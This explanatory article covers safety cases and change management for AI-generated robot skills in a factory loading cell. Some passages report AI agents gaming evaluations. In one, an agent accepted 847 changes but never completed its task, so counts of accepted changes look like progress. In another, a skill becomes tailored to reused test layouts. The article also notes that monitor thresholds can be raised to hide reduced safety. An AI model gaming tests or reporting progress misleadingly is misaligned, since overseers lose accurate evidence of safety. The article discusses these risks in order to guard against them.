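Preparing a safety case takes skilled people a long time, so developers are using generative AI for this work as well. *Automated Safety Verification for Industrial Robots*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, describes several such tools. The tools help safety engineers identify hazards, derive safety requirements and plan tests, then produce the documentation and summarise it in a safety case. The institute expects lower costs and more thorough analyses, and says that human expertise "remains indispensable". It does not report how many hazards its tools find or miss.

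An AI system could well remind a tired team of hazards such as a technician clearing a jam. But it can only work from what people have told it about the cell. If nobody has mentioned that the worker leans across the fixture, the AI system may leave that hazard out of the risk assessment, the requirements and the test plan. The omission could then be harder to notice because the three documents would be consistent.

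If the team writes its own list of hazards before seeing the AI system's, it can use the overlap to estimate how many hazards both missed. Suppose the team lists 20 hazards, the AI system lists 18, and 15 appear on both lists, which makes 23 different hazards. The team found 15 of the AI system's 18, or 83 percent. If the lists were independent, the team's 20 hazards would also be about 83 percent of the total, which suggests a total of about 24, with one still missing. If both lists relied on the same incomplete description of the cell, the true number would probably be higher. Watching a full shift at the tray would give the team information that the description left out.

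### Which evidence survives a change?

A safety case applies to the version and conditions in its top claim, so a change can undermine it whether or not the law treats the change as a substantial modification. Repeating every test after every change would be safest in principle, but Zhou and colleagues point out that this can take more physical trials than anyone can afford, and that the trials can cause harm themselves. They propose research into selective reassessment, in which engineers identify the assumptions that a change has broken and repeat only the tests that relied on them. For the loading cell, that might look like this:

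| Change | Evidence that survives | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A new part of the same weight but a different shape and finish | The speed proof, the stopping measurements and the tests of the scanner | The hazard check for the part, its measurements, and trials of recognition, grip and seating |
| A retrained policy | The specification, the measured parts, and the stopping measurements if speed and load stay within the same limits | All trials of the policy, under both old and new conditions, and the calibration of any failure detector |
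| A repair to a function that many skills share | Evidence about skills that don't use the function, and physical measurements of the cell | The tests of every skill that uses it, including skills that already worked, and any proof that relied on the old version |
| A skill moved to another robot | The task's definition of success, and proofs about the order of steps if the new equipment's signals mean the same | The risk assessment, reach, stopping distance, pinch points, grip, camera calibration, and the comparison of the twin with the robot |

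Retraining is the hardest of these changes to contain because it can change every weight in a policy, whereas an engineer can often trace the effects of an edited line of code. Good results on old tasks don't establish that the retrained policy is still safe. Zhou and colleagues cite a simulation study in which methods that reduced a policy's forgetting did not reliably preserve its safety.

A monitor may also need recalibrating. Some failure detectors use the policy's internal signals, which retraining changes, so an alarm threshold set for the old policy may not suit the new one. Raising the threshold just to reduce interruptions could hide that the policy has become less safe.

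A skill can also fail after a change to the robot's hardware or surroundings. Li and colleagues report that, in the SEAR study of coding agents, the agents' programs succeeded 94.4 percent of the time in a simulated benchmark, but only 66.0 percent under hidden hardware faults and 9 percent after the scene camera moved. The programs relied on an assumed camera position and never checked it. A VLA trained on runs of such programs still succeeded 69 percent of the time with the camera moved. In the loading cell, someone who bumps the camera bracket while cleaning could invalidate hundreds of trials, so the program should check the camera's position against a fixed mark before each shift.

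A skill is easier to move to another robot if its code separates the task from the arm. Li and colleagues report that, in tests of a system called RECENT, rewriting only the code that connected a skill to the robot's body gave a success rate of 83 percent, compared with 27 percent for regenerating the whole skill. Small edits also leave more of the old code unchanged, so more of the evidence about it still applies.

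Engineers have little data on how quickly stored skills go out of date. Li and colleagues found no robot study that made controlled changes to the physics, camera, robot or programming interface and counted how many programs in a library still worked without adaptation.

### When a growing skill library makes things worse

A library of past repairs, like the one ASPIRE keeps, usually raises a coding agent's average success rate but can lower it on individual tasks. Li and colleagues report that on one group of tasks, ASPIRE's average success rate rose from 5 percent with an empty library to 31 percent with notes from 90 earlier tasks. On one of those tasks, turning on a stove and putting a pot on it, the rate fell from 68 to 26 percent as the library grew from 50 earlier tasks to 90. In 300 simulated household trials of another system, stored skills led to success in 58 trials that would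 otherwise have failed and to failure in 32 that would have succeeded.

A repair to shared code can break other tasks in the same way. A system called DynaHarness extended a routine for putting things into a microwave to every fixture. The change passed its own before-and-after test. In the next full evaluation, five task settings that involved placing an object on a stove had 79 fewer successes in total, and undoing the change restored those successes.

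Software engineers guard against this with regression tests, which check that what worked before a change still works. These tests are slow on robots. If 200 loading skills share a grasp function and each needs 300 physical loads at 120 an hour, retesting them after one repair to that function would take 500 hours, or about three weeks of running day and night. The factory could instead test all 200 skills in simulation and use the robot only for those that handle thin, heavy or slippery parts, where a changed grip matters most.

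Testing changes before accepting them helps. Li and colleagues report that removing this step from the RoboBridge system lowered success from 83 to 69 percent on one group of tasks and from 94 to 63 percent on another. The tests also need enough trials. In another study, an AI agent revised the software around a coding agent and kept a revision only if it beat the current version. With 100 trials per round, success on new cases rose from 51 to 67 percent. With five trials per round, it ended at 47 percent, because the worse version often wins by luck in so few trials.

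A change can be rejected even if it improves the average result. One system rejected a revision that raised completions from 7 to 11 out of 50, because one task lost two earlier successes and the system's rules allowed a loss of only one. In a factory, the integrator could allow no losses on tests that involve worker safety and a few on tests of speed.

### Has anyone verified that robots can improve themselves?

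General Robotics says GRID revises its own skills. Such a system may improve its skills without getting better at making improvements. In an October 2026 survey of this research, Zhou and colleagues reserve the highest of their six levels for robots whose revised improvement procedure produces better improvements than the old one did.

To show this, researchers would have to start the old and new procedures from the same robot and experience, give them equal budgets, and have an independent evaluator score the results on several tasks. Otherwise, the newer procedure might do better only because it started with more data or a stronger robot. Zhou and colleagues conclude that no work they surveyed has demonstrated such a gain, although many of the systems did get better at their tasks. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, similarly concludes that self-improvement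 in AI more broadly is "only as real as its verification".

Li and colleagues' survey also includes a report on one long experiment, in which an AI agent proposed 847 changes to a simulated robot's skills over 123 rounds and accepted 57 of them. One perception skill grew to 3,056 lines, and people made 113 repairs to the surrounding software. The robot never completed the target task in 486 attempts, but a factory manager who saw only the number of accepted changes would have thought the project was going well.

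A test can also become less reliable with repeated use. If a coding agent revises the loading skill every week and keeps whichever version scores best on the same 50 tray layouts, the skill will gradually become tailored to those layouts. Zhou and colleagues recommend separating the results that guide improvement from the evidence for the final assessment. The integrator could set aside 20 layouts that the agent never uses and replace them once their results have influenced a revision.

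### Version records and staged release

To know which evidence still applies, the factory has to record exactly what it tested. For the loading cell, the record would include the skill, the shared functions it calls, any model weights, the digital twin, the judge, the safety settings, the gripper fingers and the batch of parts. Zhou and colleagues would also include human interventions, because a trial in which an operator nudged the part into place is not evidence that the skill works without help.

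The record should link each result to the judge that produced it. If engineers discover that the camera judge accepts parts leaning on the fixture's rim, they can find every approval that relied on it. The report on the 123-round experiment proposes making conclusions expire automatically when the judge they relied on changes.

Zhou and colleagues point out that accepting a new version and releasing it are separate decisions. An AI system may keep a version because it scores better, but someone still has to authorise that version to move a real arm under stated conditions. The engineer can release it in stages, first behind closed guards, then in one production cell, then in the others.

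Suppose a new version drops one part in every 1,000 loads, and the cell's cover catches the parts. If the factory installs the version in one cell first, that cell completes 3,000 loads in 25 hours. It drops three parts on average in that time, and has a 95 percent chance of dropping at least one and revealing the fault. If the factory installed the version in 20 cells at once, they would drop about 60 parts in the same time. A staged release limits the damage from faults like this, but it can't provide the millions of hours of evidence that a safety function would need.

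The risk from frequent releases also adds up. If each weekly version has at most a 0.1 percent chance of causing a dangerous event, the chance of at least one in a year could be as high as 5.2 percent. Zhou and colleagues note that adding the weekly limits is valid only if they remain correct as the system changes, and that the total must include rejected versions if they ran on the robot.

The factory should keep the previous version so that it can go back. Going back restores the software but not the rest of the robot cell. If a technician fitted new gripper fingers after the update, nobody has tested the old skill with them. Going back also won't fix worn brakes or remove oil from a part.

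### Watching the skill in production

*ACCESS* (2024) proposes designing a system around a safety case that evolves with it, and argues that some assurance work for robots has to move from development into operation. It demonstrates the approach on an autonomous underwater vehicle. In the loading cell, the integrator could either monitor each assumption in the safety case or set a date by which it must be checked again. For example, a force sensor could detect slipping parts, and a technician could measure the stopping distance every month.

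The integrator can calculate how many automatically counted retries should raise an alarm. If the arm normally retries one load in 100, an eight-hour shift of 960 loads should include about 10 retries. If retries are independent, 20 or more would occur by chance in fewer than one shift in 400, so the responsible engineer should investigate any shift with that many.

The log should record what the skill proposed as well as what the arm did. Suppose the safety filter slows the arm twice a day in January and 200 times a day in March. The arm's movements may look equally safe in both months, but in March the skill depends on the filter far more often, and the engineer should find out why before the filter fails.

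### Can a safety case become mere paperwork?

*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) notes that standards for road vehicles, railways and radioactive waste management recommend safety cases. It also reports that researchers and practitioners have complained about weak guidance on building a good argument, poor treatment of uncertainty, dependence on the regulatory culture, and confirmation bias (the tendency to look for evidence that supports existing beliefs).

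Confirmation bias is a serious risk because the people who write a safety case usually want the system approved. Suppose the integrator has promised the loading cell for Monday. The team records 300 successful loads and dismisses 12 failures as set-up errors. If those failures were real, the skill failed in nearly 4 percent of attempts, but the team still writes "300 loads without a failure" in the safety case. AI tools could make this worse by producing a polished document in an afternoon, whether or not the evidence is sound.

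The usual response is an independent challenge, in which the factory gives the complete logs to an engineer who had no part in the project and asks her to argue that the cell is unsafe. She needs time on the robot, access to the worker at the tray, and the authority to delay the release. She shouldn't report to the manager who promised that the cell would be ready on Monday. She might examine the 12 failures, try the robot with oily parts, and discover that the worker leans across the fixture.

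Independent challenge can become a formality too, particularly if the challenger sees only the documents that the project team chose. The factory can test for this by occasionally putting a known flaw in the evidence, such as a stopping measurement taken without a part in the gripper, and checking whether the challenger finds it before the cell goes into use.
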